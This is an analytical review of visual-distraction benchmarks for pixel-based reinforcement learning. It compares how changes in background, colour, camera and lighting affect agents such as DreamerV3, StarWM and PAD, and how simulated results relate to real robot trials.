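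MaskLAM tolerates imperfect masks. Its error stayed nearly flat when a grey patch covered up to 75% of the body's bounding box, while the error of a version without the masked loss more than doubled. Someone still has to indicate which object is the agent, but one box per task is enough in these simulators because the body always starts in the same place. Agents trained on DMC-VB are not given this information and must infer from the recorded actions which pixels belong to the body.

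## Which visual changes hurt most, and which scores can be compared

The six benchmarks share many tasks, but results that two papers report as "Walker Walk with a video background" often come from different tests.

| Benchmark | What changes | How it enters the image | Present in training? | Test items held out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural video (2018) | background or floor | footage replaces pixels after rendering | yes | no, in the MuJoCo tests |
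| DeepMind Control Remastered | floor, backdrop, body colour, camera, light | new scene settings before rendering | no | yes, 100 new scenes |
| DMControl Generalization Benchmark | colours, or a video background | new scene colours; video on the skybox or in place of the whole background | no | yes |
| Distracting Control Suite | camera, colours, background | new scene settings before rendering | yes in the main benchmark; no in the first experiment | 30 clips reserved for one experiment |
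| RL-ViGen | colours, video, light, camera, scene layout, robot | scene settings in five simulators | no | yes |
| DMC-VB | body colour, background, camera; textures in the mazes | rendered into the recordings | yes | yes, new ones of the same type |

The training column matters most for reading a score, because agents in three of the benchmarks never meet a distraction before the test.

### How much of the clean score survives

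Kinds of change are easiest to compare by the share of its clean return that an agent keeps. Grigsby and Qi changed one factor at a time on six tasks, for agents that had trained only in the default scene. Averaging the shares over the six tasks gives this picture:

| What changes | SAC+AE | SAC with crops | SAC with crops and colour jitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 88% | 86% | 91% |
| Camera | 27% | 58% | 57% |
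| Body colour | 53% | 54% | 91% |
| Floor | 12% | 25% | 66% |
| Background | 13% | 21% | 37% |
| Everything | 7% | 7% | 16% |

With SAC+AE and SAC with crops, new floors and backgrounds do by far the most damage and new lighting does the least. With colour jitter, backgrounds are still the worst factor, but a moved camera does more damage than a new floor, and new body colours do as little harm as new lighting. The 21% for backgrounds is slightly inflated by Cartpole Balance, where the agent kept 43%. Even an agent facing every change at once gets 22% on that task, because the pole takes a while to fall. Without Cartpole Balance, the share is 17%.

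Stone and colleagues also found that agents trained in the clean environment were most sensitive to new backgrounds. But the order shifts once the distraction is also present during training. These are the shares kept in that case, averaged over the four methods that use random crops:

| Setting | Camera | Colour | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, static | 85% | 91% | 50% |
| Easy, dynamic | 77% | 93% | 77% |
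| Medium, static | 58% | 79% | 49% |
| Medium, dynamic | 50% | 80% | 80% |

When the backgrounds are still photographs, they lower scores more than any other factor at both the easy and medium levels. When they are playing videos, they do no more harm than camera changes at the easy level, and at the medium level the moving camera halves the score while the videos lower it by a fifth. A video doesn't change the body's pixels, so an agent that sees enough footage can learn to ignore it. A camera change moves or distorts the body in the image, so the agent has to recognize the same posture from a different picture.

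So backgrounds hurt most when the agent has never seen one, and it would be wrong to call them the hardest distraction in general.

The labels "colour" and "video" also cover different amounts of the picture. In the experiments that introduced PAD, a method that keeps adapting at test time, plain SAC kept an average of 61% of its clean score over six tasks with random colours and 62% with video. These similar scores don't show that colour and background changes are equally harmful, because the colour test recoloured the body, floor and backdrop, while the video left the floor in place. In video_hard, where the video also replaced the floor, SAC with crops kept about 7% of its clean score on Walker Walk.

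### Is a colour change mild or severe?

The benchmarks seem to give conflicting results on how much colour changes hurt. In the Distracting Control Suite, colour is the mildest of the three changes, but in the remastered suite, SAC with crops kept only 28% of its return on Ball in Cup Catch when the body changed colour.

The obvious explanation is that the two suites change colours by different amounts. In the Distracting Control Suite, a colour channel starts each episode at most β away from its original brightness, and β/2 away on average. That is 0.05 at the easy level and 0.1 at the medium level, on a scale where 1 is the whole range from dark to bright. The remastered suite draws the body colour from the full range. If it draws evenly, the average distance from an original brightness x is

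(x² + (1 − x)²) / 2

The average shift is 0.25 for a channel of medium brightness and 0.5 for one that started fully dark or fully bright. The Distracting Control Suite would need a β between 0.5 and 1 to produce an average shift that large.

Stone and colleagues' best agents lost half their score at a colour difficulty of 0.6, and Grigsby and Qi's agent with crops lost 46% on average with a new body colour. The two suites therefore agree quite well when the colour changes are roughly the same size. Colour changes are mild in Stone and colleagues' suite mostly because its presets use small values of β. The match is rough because Stone and colleagues recolour every body in the scene and use a partly different set of tasks. The real shifts at 0.6 are also somewhat smaller than the formula gives, since each channel is limited to values between 0 and 1.

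The range does not explain why Ball in Cup Catch fell so far below the other five tasks, where the same agent kept between 46% and 66%. One likely reason is that this task gives reward only while the ball is in the cup, so an agent that slightly misreads the image gets nothing, whereas a walker that stumbles still gets part of its reward. Colour jitter raised the share on this task to 97%, so the scene still contains the information the agent needs.

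Jitter succeeds, yet Stone and colleagues found that training with changing colours hardly helped. The difference may lie in how the colours reach the agent. With jitter, the agent collects its experience in a clean scene, and augmentation then recolours each stored moment repeatedly while the right answer stays the same. In the Distracting Control Suite, the agent sees each moment in only one set of colours and has to learn the task while the colours vary. Nobody has tested both approaches with the same colour range.

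### One name, several tests

Papers also change the settings of a benchmark and keep its name. Two from late summer 2026 show how far this can go.

*STARWM* (Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues, 2026) uses the clips and rendering of video_hard, the test set in which a video replaces the whole background. In the ordered version, the clip advances by one frame per simulator step. In the shuffled version, each step shows a random frame from the episode's clip. The agents train with the videos in view, and the paper describes a single pool of 100 clips with no separate test set. Hansen and Wang designed video_hard as a zero-shot test, so a score of 850 on Walker Walk in *STARWM* cannot be compared with SODA's 381 or SMG's 814.

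In Reacher, the camera points straight down and never shows the backdrop, so *STARWM* pastes DAVIS frames behind the arm instead. Reacher's background therefore differs from those of the other tasks in both its source and how it is added to the image.

*TaskSense* calls its benchmark the Distracting Control Suite, but uses only one of the suite's three distractions. It replaces the background with an unrelated DAVIS frame at every step, so the background no longer moves smoothly, and it leaves the camera and colours unchanged. The paper discloses these changes and calls the result substantially harder than the original, but doesn't test the two side by side.

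*GIRL* (Hiremath, 2026), a preprint, takes a third approach and puts one still frame from Kinetics-400 behind the body in each episode. It doesn't use an existing benchmark's name, but its term for the tasks, "visual-distractor variants", could also describe the other two tests. Its scores are of little use because the preprint reports only averages over groups of tasks and still contains unfilled placeholder values.

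### Why the order of the frames matters

A still photograph, an ordered video and a set of shuffled frames may look equally cluttered in a single screenshot. For a world model they are quite different, and the training objective of DreamerV3 shows why. DreamerV3 is the backbone of StarWM, TaskSense and many other recent methods. Its internal state has a memory h, which carries over from step to step, and a part z, which records what the current image o adds. Apart from a minor term for the end of an episode, training minimises

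image error + reward error + β · KL( q(z | h, o) ‖ p(z | h) )

Here β is a fixed weight, unrelated to the difficulty scale above. The distribution q is the model's estimate of z after processing the image, and p is its prediction from memory alone. The KL term measures how far apart the two are. An image detail adds to this term every time it could not be predicted from memory, and otherwise adds nothing.

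A still photograph gives the model new background information only once per episode. An ordered video adds a little at each step, since each frame resembles the last. Shuffled frames bring an entirely new picture every time, which the model cannot predict from memory. In all three cases, storing the background reduces the image error, because the background fills most of the pixels. Storing it is easy when the video is predictable and hard when the frames are shuffled. On this reasoning, a model that reconstructs its images should spend more of its capacity on an ordered video than on shuffled frames, and should do better when the frames are shuffled.

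Each pair in the table below gives the return with ordered frames, then with shuffled frames. R2-Dreamer is a version of Dreamer that drops image reconstruction and trains its encodings to carry little redundant information.

| Task | DreamerV3 | R2-Dreamer | StarWM | StarWM with reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker Walk | 327 → 517 | 936 → 158 | 905 → 851 | 857 → 873 |
| Walker Run | 95 → 191 | 472 → 57 | 379 → 435 | 503 → 536 |
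| Cheetah Run | 73 → 213 | 427 → 150 | 453 → 469 | 405 → 432 |
| Cartpole Swingup | 160 → 144 | 652 → 140 | 309 → 563 | 771 → 651 |
| Finger Spin | 218 → 391 | 600 → 98 | 465 → 414 | 391 → 460 |
| Ball in Cup Catch | 118 → 23 | 359 → 239 | 114 → 98 | 304 → 303 |
| Mean | 165 → 247 | 574 → 140 | 437 → 472 | 538 → 542 |

DreamerV3 behaves mostly as predicted. It scores higher with shuffled frames than with ordered video on four of the six tasks, and on three of them by a factor of about 1.8 or more. The improvement is more convincing because the agents had only one million environment steps with shuffled frames, compared with three million with ordered video. *TaskSense* claims that independent frames are the harder setting, but these scores contradict that, at least for DreamerV3, the baseline that paper uses.

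R2-Dreamer, by contrast, scores lower in the shuffled setting on all six tasks. Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues explain that its objective relies on structure over time, which shuffling destroys. That may be right, but R2-Dreamer also received only a third of the training in the shuffled setting, and the final scores don't show how much each factor contributed. Without a run of equal length, the fall from 574 to 140 is an upper limit on the effect of shuffling.

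The reasoning about capacity therefore applies to DreamerV3, which reconstructs its images, but not to a model that learns without reconstruction. Even for DreamerV3 it is incomplete. In a small diagnostic environment with a coloured shape on random DAVIS frames, the researchers moved the shape to a random place at every step. DreamerV3's state still recorded the position almost exactly, with a squared error of 0.006 against 0.071 for a constant guess. So it stores unpredictable details when they help to reconstruct the image. This would explain why it still loses about 70% of its clean score, which averaged 826, when the frames are shuffled.

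### What StarWM adds

StarWM lets only chosen regions of the image into the state. It divides the encoder's output into an 8 by 8 grid, and four attention maps select cells from it. Two signals train these maps:

- an inverse-dynamics signal, which asks for the action that led from one moment to the next, as PAD does
- a contrastive signal, which pulls neighbouring frames together and pushes apart frames drawn at random from the training batch

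The image error still trains the content of the selected regions, but it cannot change which regions the maps select. A second network reconstructs everything else, and the agent discards that network's output when imagining the future.

The order of the background video's frames directly affects the contrastive signal. The random frames used for contrast mostly come from other episodes, so the signal favours anything that stays similar within an episode and differs between episodes. When the video's frames are shuffled, the body is the main thing that fits this description. When they play in order, the video fits it too, and some of the attention goes to the background. Researchers raised the same concern about contrastive methods on driving videos.

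The effect is clearest for objects that the agent does not move directly. In another version of the diagnostic environment, an extra object stays in place for the whole episode. A predictor could recover the object's position from the state well when the background frames were random (R² of 0.80, where 1 is perfect) but hardly at all when they played in order (0.13). On Reacher, where the target also stays still, the return was 690 with shuffled frames and 391 with ordered ones. Adding a reward signal to the attention raised the return with ordered frames to 789, because the reward depends on the target.

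Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues claim that the two versions of StarWM are the only methods robust to both kinds of video, which is true on average. But on Ball in Cup Catch the default version scored about 100 in both settings, below the 150 that a blind agent earned in the PAD experiments. The version with reward scored 300, which still misses most of the possible return. With ordered video, R2-Dreamer ranks first, averaging 574 against StarWM's 538, and Zhang and colleagues estimate that the reward version has a 46% chance of beating it on a given run. With shuffled frames, R2-Dreamer falls below plain DreamerV3, so its rank depends on which kind of video a study tests.

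### The same baseline in two papers

*TaskSense* and *STARWM* both test DreamerV3 with frames that change at random. Both use images of 64 by 64 pixels and an action repeat of 2, which makes them about as similar as two independent papers get. Four tasks overlap:

| Task | DreamerV3 in *TaskSense* | DreamerV3 in *STARWM* | TaskSense | StarWM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker Walk | 738 | 517 | 894 | 851 |
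| Walker Run | 286 | 191 | 531 | 435 |
| Cheetah Run | 267 | 213 | 402 | 469 |
| Cartpole Swingup | 125 | 144 | 140 | 563 |

DreamerV3 scored 221 points more on Walker Walk in *TaskSense* than in *STARWM*, after half as many training steps. Several differences could explain the gap. *STARWM* uses video_hard, which removes the floor. *TaskSense* uses the Distracting Control Suite, which keeps the floor for the walker and the cheetah, and mentions no change to that. The background videos also differ. *TaskSense* builds on the official DreamerV3 code, while *STARWM* builds on a reimplementation in another framework.

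The code alone can change scores a great deal. The reimplementation scored 555 on Finger Spin in the clean environment, while the original DreamerV3 paper reports 886. *STARWM* divides every score by the reimplementation's clean score and calls the result a recovery ratio. R2-Dreamer's score of 600 with ordered video is therefore a recovery of 108%, but it would be 68% if divided by the original 886.

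The baselines differ by up to 221 points, so the gaps between TaskSense and StarWM on the first three tasks don't show which method is better. Only the gap on Cartpole Swingup is large enough to suggest a real difference, and there the TaskSense agent did about as well as a blind one. Comparisons within each paper are more reliable because both groups ran their baselines in the altered setting themselves.

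### Steps, seeds and averages

Training budgets are hard to compare even when the number of environment steps is the same. On Cartpole Swingup, Stone and colleagues hold each action for 8 steps, and *TaskSense* holds it for 2. In 500,000 steps, the first agent makes 62,500 decisions and the second makes 250,000.

Image size also changes the task. *TaskSense* and *StarWM* use 64 by 64 images, which have 42% fewer pixels than the 84 by 84 images that SAC-based agents usually receive. This matters most for small objects, such as the ball in the ball-in-cup task. In *StarWM*, each cell of the attention grid covers 8 by 8 pixels, which the paper acknowledges can be too coarse for tiny objects.

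With few runs, the mean score may be far from the score of any single run. R2-Dreamer's mean of 359 on Ball in Cup Catch with ordered video has a standard deviation of 405 over three runs, which is only possible if at least one run did well and at least one nearly failed. StarWM's mean of 379 on Walker Run has a standard deviation of 190. Stone and colleagues use five runs and print in bold every result that is not significantly different from the best, which is a simple way to stop readers from ranking methods by noise.

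Averages over tasks also hide large differences between tasks. *TaskSense* reports a mean of 490 with distractions, against 397 for DreamerV3, and claims that its method wins on every task. Three of the six tasks, Walker Run, Walker Walk and Cheetah Run, account for about 96% of that lead. On Walker Stand both agents score close to the maximum (972 and 966), and on Hopper Hop both score close to zero (1.9 and 0.7). In the clean environment, the paper describes its method as matching DreamerV3 on nearly all tasks, but on Walker Run it scored 474 and DreamerV3 scored 724.

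The choice of tasks also affects the average. *TaskSense*, *STARWM* and the original Distracting Control Suite each report a mean over six tasks, but only Walker Walk, Cheetah Run and Cartpole Swingup appear in all three. Including Walker Stand, which DreamerV3 nearly solves with distractions, raises every method's mean, while including Hopper Hop lowers it.

### What a paper has to state

A reader can place a score from one of these benchmarks next to another only if the paper gives:

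- every kind of change that was switched on, with its range in units (degrees, brightness, number of clips), since "colour" or "easy" can mean very different amounts
- whether the agent trained with the distractions, and whether the test used clips or scenes it had never seen
- the source of the footage, whether the frames are still, ordered or shuffled, and how many of them pass between two decisions
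- whether the floor stays visible
- the image size, the action repeat and the number of environment steps
- which code the baselines come from, and their clean scores in that code
- the return on each task, with the number of runs and their spread
- the return of an agent that cannot see, trained in the same setting

Recent papers vary in how much of this information they report. *STARWM* covers most of it in its appendix. *TaskSense* does not state whether the floor stays visible and lists its returns without their spread, and *GIRL* gives its distractor scores only as averages over groups of tasks. Stone and colleagues included a blind agent, as did the PAD experiments, which takes only one extra training run per task and seed. Without that comparison, a return of 140 on Cartpole Swingup could be mistaken for a modest success.

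## Do these perturbations resemble distraction in the real world?

The benchmarks' designers meant them to represent conditions that robots meet in the real world. Hansen and colleagues note that a policy usually has to work in a different environment from the one it trained in, and they call robustness to subtle changes, such as changes in colour, essential for deployment. *MaDi* mentions a household robot working in clutter. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* gives the example of a self-driving car, which must track the road, the signals and other vehicles but can ignore the leaves on nearby trees.

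A robot that moves to another kitchen sees new walls and lamps, and someone will eventually bump its camera. It is less clear whether a video playing behind a simulated walker reproduces such changes well enough for scores in simulation to predict how a real robot will behave.

### Real footage on a distant screen

Clips from Kinetics and DAVIS contain the colours, textures and motion of real places, which is why researchers chose them over noise. But the suites project each clip onto the skybox or paste it over the background, so it behaves like a film on a distant screen.

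A film has no parallax of its own. When a real camera moves sideways by a distance Δx, an object at distance Z shifts in the picture by about

f · Δx / Z

pixels, where f is the camera's focal length measured in pixels. With f = 100 and a movement of 5 cm between frames, a cupboard 2.5 metres away shifts by 2 pixels and a building 50 metres away by a tenth of a pixel. Objects in a video background do not shift this way when the agent's camera moves. Any parallax in the clip comes from the movements of whoever filmed it.

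A real room would slide past a walker at a rate that depends on its walking speed, so a real background partly reveals the walker's state. An agent could come to rely on that and then misjudge its speed in a larger room. A video background removes this clue, so an agent cannot learn to rely on it.

The background video also doesn't affect the light on the walker, which is as bright in front of a dark street as in front of a beach. In a real room, furniture casts shadows on a robot and coloured walls tint it. The walker is a clean computer rendering in front of a photograph, and an encoder may learn to separate the two by texture alone. A real robot's camera films both the arm and the room, so its images don't have this contrast between rendering and photograph.

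Finally, a background video never passes in front of the body. The PAD experiments tested coloured shapes in front of the body, but Hansen and Wang left these shapes out of the DMControl Generalization Benchmark.

There is a principled reason to leave out anything that hides the task. *MaDi* defines a pixel as a distraction in a given state if the optimal policy and its value stay the same whatever colour the pixel takes. A person who walks in front of the arm changes pixels that matter, so the person is not a distraction in this sense. (Taken literally, the definition is too generous, because repainting any single pixel of a leg would hardly change the best action. The neighbouring pixels still show where the leg is.)

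### Distractions that react to the robot

Byrd, Wright and Ha (2026), in *CF-JEPA*, write the assumption behind all these tests as an equation. They split the state s into a part that the robot controls, s_c, and a part that it doesn't, s_u, and let each evolve separately:

T(s′ | s, a) = T_c(s_c′ | s_c, a) · T_u(s_u′ | s_u)

The action a appears only in the first factor, and neither part affects the other. The suites' videos, drifting colours and camera walks all satisfy this equation. Hansen and colleagues describe the surroundings in their tests as "not correlated with the reward signals".

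Byrd and colleagues also note that a person working next to the robot would break the assumption that the "uncontrolled" part of the scene is separate from the robot's actions and its task. If the person steps back when the arm comes close, the robot has affected the "uncontrolled" part of the scene. If the person then moves the cube, that part has changed the task. Byrd and colleagues write that their method would need to be extended to cover this case.

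The assumption matters because several methods use it to decide which features to keep. PAD, StarWM and CF-JEPA all learn to predict the robot's action from successive images, which favours features that change with the action. If a person reacts to the arm, these methods would therefore tend to keep information about the person rather than filter it out, which may be desirable for safety.

An object that the robot can't control may still be the most important thing in the picture. This already happens in simulation in Reacher Easy, where the arm cannot move the target. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning* suggests that many methods do badly on this task because they concentrate on what the actions influence.

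Real distractions can also correlate with reward without any causal link. Suppose a warehouse robot trains mostly on the day shift, when its human helpers also keep the shelves tidy. Daylight then correlates with success, and the robot may do worse at night even if the shelves are just as tidy. The suites draw their backgrounds at random, so a background never predicts reward. A benchmark for this problem would need to include such a correlation in training and remove it at test time.

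The default scenes happen to contain a few such clues, like the walker's shadow and the floor pattern, which video_hard removes. In this respect video_hard may be the more realistic test, although a real walker would always have a floor.

### What the suites leave out

Fang and colleagues instead object that the existing suites emphasise changes of scene and viewpoint, while weather, sensor noise, motion blur and compression damage the image itself and can obscure the body.

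| Condition | Which of the six benchmarks include it |
|---|---|
| New background | all six |
| Moved camera | remastered suite, Distracting Control Suite, RL-ViGen, DMC-VB |
| New lighting | remastered suite, RL-ViGen |
| Darkness or rain | RL-ViGen, in its driving tasks |
| Objects in front of the body | none, although the PAD experiments tried it |
| Motion blur, sensor noise, compression | none |

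The 2018 experiments used Gaussian noise as a control, replacing either the whole image or the background with it. A noisy sensor doesn't replace either one, so these experiments don't test robustness to sensor noise.

Fang and colleagues built a suite for these conditions that applies rain, snow, haze, motion blur, noise, low light or JPEG compression to the images of Control Suite tasks. At each decision, the current condition continues with a probability of 0.8 and otherwise switches to one of the other six, so each lasts five decisions on average. A DreamerV3 agent that averaged 769 on clean images averaged 562 on the degraded ones. The loss varied widely between tasks, with Walker Walk falling from 974 to 915 and Cheetah Run from 749 to 13. Part of the loss may come from the background, because this agent had trained on images with the background removed and the degraded images apparently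 still had it.

Low light and blur remove information, as an extreme camera angle does, so a drop in return would no longer measure perception alone. Leaving them out of a test of distraction is therefore reasonable, but a robot in the real world still has to cope with low light and blur.

### The case for a simplified test

A test can measure something useful without resembling the real world. Eye charts look nothing like roads, but they help decide who may drive. In a simulator, a researcher can change the background while keeping the friction, reward and starting positions fixed, which is hard to do in a real room.

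Distractors that look nothing like a real scene can still expose a general fault in a model. Byrd and colleagues used plain coloured rectangles that slide along the edge of the picture, two at a time, and never cover the task. They tested LeWM, a world model that predicts encodings of future images instead of the images themselves. In its own paper, LeWM succeeds in 86% of trials on a Reacher task and 96% on pushing a T-shaped block. With the rectangles present in both training and testing, it succeeded in 7% and 1%, because the encoder's output had collapsed to a small range of values that no longer showed where the arm was. CF-JEPA, which stores the rectangles in a separate part of its state, succeeded in 48% and 87% on the same tasks.

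The argument holds only if the task requires that ability. In another of their tasks, a robot arm moves a cube, and CF-JEPA still succeeded in 70% of trials with 128 rectangles on screen. But success stayed the same even when the researchers covered the whole scene or moved the camera until the robot was out of frame. This was because the arm's controller accepts target hand positions directly, so the agent needs only the goal picture. When they switched to a task in which the agent sets the joint positions and has to see the arm, the methods' success rates differed again. With 16 rectangles, CF-JEPA brought the cube within 2 cm of its goal in 35% of trials, and LeWM in 21%.

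If a policy fails a simplified test, there is therefore good reason to expect it to struggle on a robot. Passing doesn't show that the policy can handle conditions the test omits, and only trials with physical robots can show how much the test leaves out.

### A patterned cloth and disco lights

Hansen and colleagues trained PAD and three alternatives in simulation, then moved them to a real Kinova Gen3 arm without calibrating the camera or the lighting. One task was to reach a red disc and the other to push a cube onto it. The arm worked in a plain setting that roughly resembled the simulation, on a patterned tablecloth, and under moving disco lights. Each method made 25 attempts per setting, spread over five goal positions. These are the numbers of successes out of 25:

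| Task and setting | SAC | SAC with domain randomization | SAC with action prediction | PAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach, plain | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Reach, cloth | 12 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| Reach, disco lights | 18 | 19 | 22 | 23 |
| Push, plain | 22 | 22 | 23 | 25 |
| Push, cloth | 15 | 16 | 16 | 22 |
| Push, disco lights | 15 | 17 | 18 | 21 |

Plain SAC kept between 48% and 72% of its successes when the scene changed. In the Control Suite, it kept about 60% of its return with new colours or a video background. Success and return are different measures, but the losses are similar, which gives some support to the simulated tests.

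In the pushing task, the cloth greatly increased friction as well as changing the appearance of the scene. PAD can adapt to both changes, so its lead there (22 successes against 16) does not come only from adapting to the visual change. When Hansen and colleagues changed only the physics of the simulated pushing task (masses, friction, arm position and speed), PAD succeeded in 76% of trials and plain SAC in 56%. Friction probably matters little for reaching, so SAC's fall from 25 successes to 12 on the cloth in that task is the clearest visual effect in the table. Gaps of one or two successes in 25 could easily be chance.

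### Benchmark videos on a real monitor

The robot test in *MaDi* keeps the physics the same and changes only the picture. A UR5 arm with a camera on its tip has to move towards a red circle on a monitor. The agents trained on the robot itself for 100,000 steps, with a plain screen, and then faced five videos from the DMControl Generalization Benchmark playing behind the circle. Each method had five training runs. The table gives the reward per step at the end of an episode, when the arm should have reached the target:

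| Screen | SAC | RAD | SVEA | MaDi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.38 | 1.32 | 1.18 | 1.95 |
| Video | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.74 |
| Share kept | 23% | 18% | 40% | 38% |

MaDi earned the most reward both on the plain screen and with videos playing. SVEA kept about the same share of its reward when the videos played, so MaDi's lead over it comes mostly from learning the task better on the plain screen. SAC and RAD rarely completed the task with videos playing. All the agents moved more slowly than in training, which the researchers attribute to unfamiliar images prompting actions that don't fit together in sequence.

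The arm is real, but the distraction is still the benchmark's own footage on a flat surface, and the target always stays visible in front of it. A program also computes the reward from the camera image by finding red pixels and giving more credit to those near the centre, so a red car in a video could in principle raise the reward. The video would then not be a distraction, which by definition does not affect the reward.

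### A robot policy in a dim room

Fang and colleagues tested conditions that the six benchmarks mostly lack. They used π0.5, a policy with about three billion parameters that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs a sequence of 50 robot movements. They fine-tuned it on 193 demonstrations, which people recorded by steering a Piper arm remotely in the test environment. The arm had one fixed camera and one on its wrist. An operator judged 20 trials in each condition, with and without ACO-MoE repairing the images first:

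| Condition | Cube into box, without repair | With repair | Cup onto coaster, without repair | With repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Motion blur | 1 | 19 | 2 | 16 |
| Dim room with added noise | 0 | 18 | 0 | 15 |

π0.5 never failed on clean images but almost never succeeded under blur or in the dark. None of the six benchmarks would have revealed the weakness to blur. The test did not include a new background, so it does not show how π0.5 would handle the changes in the benchmarks.

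The blur is severe and somewhat artificial. At the level used here, software smears each frame along a line about a quarter as long as the picture's shorter side. The direction changes with every frame, whereas real blur follows the movement of the camera or the object.

The dim room was real, although Fang and colleagues also added noise to both camera streams. When they instead used software to cut the brightness to 28% and added at least as much noise, the policy without repair still succeeded in at least 8 of 10 trials. In the real dim room it succeeded in none of 40, so a synthetic version of a real condition can evidently be much too mild. The room may simply have been darker. Another possible reason is that dividing every pixel value by the same number keeps the contrasts between objects, while a real camera in poor light records less detail and may lengthen its exposure, which adds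 blur.

Most of the other conditions had little effect. Fang and colleagues fed the policy recorded frames and measured the error between its predicted movements and the human demonstrations. Rain, snow, haze, noise and JPEG compression, all synthetic, changed the error by at most 8% even at full strength. Full-strength blur raised it by 134% and full-strength low light by 117%. If other policies behave the same way, blur and low light are the missing conditions worth adding first.

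The high scores with repair are also limited as evidence. The repair network was trained on frames from the same robot's demonstrations, degraded with the same software, so its training data included the kind of blur used in the test. The dim room is better evidence because the training data contained only simulated darkness.

### Scanned rooms as backgrounds

Realistic ManiSkill aims for more realism in simulation by placing a robot arm in front of scans of real indoor spaces from the Matterport3D dataset. The arm has to lift a cube or turn a tap. Each episode uses one of 88 scenes and keeps it fixed, and training and testing draw on the same 88.

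*Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning* tested its method, VIBES, both there and on the Distracting Control Suite. VIBES is a version of Dreamer without image reconstruction. It builds on bisimulation, the idea behind DBC, under which two moments with the same arm posture and different wallpaper count as equivalent. For each step, training maximises

log [ p(s_t | s_{t−1}, a_{t−1}) / p_adv(s_t | full history) ] + log p(r_t | s_t, a_t)

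Here s is the encoded state, a the action and r the reward. Two networks predict the next encoded state. One (p) uses only the current state and action, and the other (p_adv) also uses every earlier image. If p_adv predicts better, the encoding has lost information that helps predict the next state, and training pushes the encoder to restore it. The last term trains the encoder to keep the information needed to predict the reward.

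This objective alone does not remove the background, since an encoding that kept everything would also satisfy it. The encoding is pushed to discard information because the state has only 50 numbers, each with a fixed amount of random noise added, which leaves little capacity for background detail. This worked well on the Distracting Control Suite, especially on Reacher Easy, where VIBES scored 930 and the next-best published method scored 598.

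The table compares four methods. The Distracting Control Suite figures are averages over six tasks at the easy setting, with all distractions moving and unseen videos at test time.

| Method | Distracting Control Suite | Lift Cube | Turn Faucet |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIBES | 701 | 562 | 757 |
| VIBES without the second predictor | 606 | 509 | 365 |
| HRSSM | 599 | 284 | 278 |
| DreamerV3 | 277 | 607 | 851 |

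DreamerV3 comes last on the Distracting Control Suite and first in the scanned rooms, although its lead over VIBES there is not statistically significant. HRSSM, another Dreamer variant without reconstruction, scores twice as high as DreamerV3 on the first benchmark and less than half as high on the second. The comparison is flawed because HRSSM's scores for the rooms come from its own paper, and DreamerV3 had about twice as many interactions with the rooms as VIBES did.

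Still, the reversal makes sense, because a fixed room, like a still photograph, is easy for a reconstructing model to store, and with only 88 rooms the model can learn them all. In DreamerV3's encoding, about 41% of a frame's nearest neighbours from other episodes showed the same room, compared with 6% to 8% for VIBES and about 1% by chance. DreamerV3 grouped frames largely by room, yet it controlled the arm well.

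The scenes that look more realistic were the easier test for this kind of model. They contain real furniture, but nobody walks through them, and the agent never has to work in a room it hasn't seen. The Distracting Control Suite looks less realistic, but its scenes change over time in a more realistic way.

### Does a simulated ranking carry over to a robot?

For someone choosing a method, how the methods rank matters more than their scores. None of the three robot studies calculates how well rankings in simulation predict rankings on hardware, but two contain enough numbers for a rough check.

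*MaDi* tested the same four methods in simulation and on a real robot. Average scores on video_easy, video_hard and the Distracting Control Suite all gave the same ranking, with MaDi first, then SVEA, RAD and SAC. With videos on the robot's monitor, RAD and SAC swapped places, but the difference between them was small. This agreement is encouraging but weak evidence, since a random ordering of four methods would match at least five of the six pairs one time in six. The robot test also used the benchmark's videos, which makes agreement more likely than it would be in an ordinary room.

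In the PAD experiments, the rankings in simulation and on the robot agree less. PAD came first on average in both. Domain randomization had the lowest average of the four methods in the Control Suite, both with new colours and with videos. On the real arm, it came second in the 100 trials with the cloth or the disco lights, with 72 successes against 86 for PAD, 70 for action prediction and 60 for plain SAC.

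The tasks also differ between simulation and robot in both studies, so a change in rank may come from the task instead of the distraction. A better experiment would be to train perhaps a dozen methods on one robot task and on a simulated copy of it, then alter the background, the light and the camera in both. This need not take very much robot time. In *MaDi*, a training run of 100,000 steps at 40 milliseconds each takes about 67 minutes, so a dozen methods with five runs each would need about 67 hours, plus time for resets and tests.
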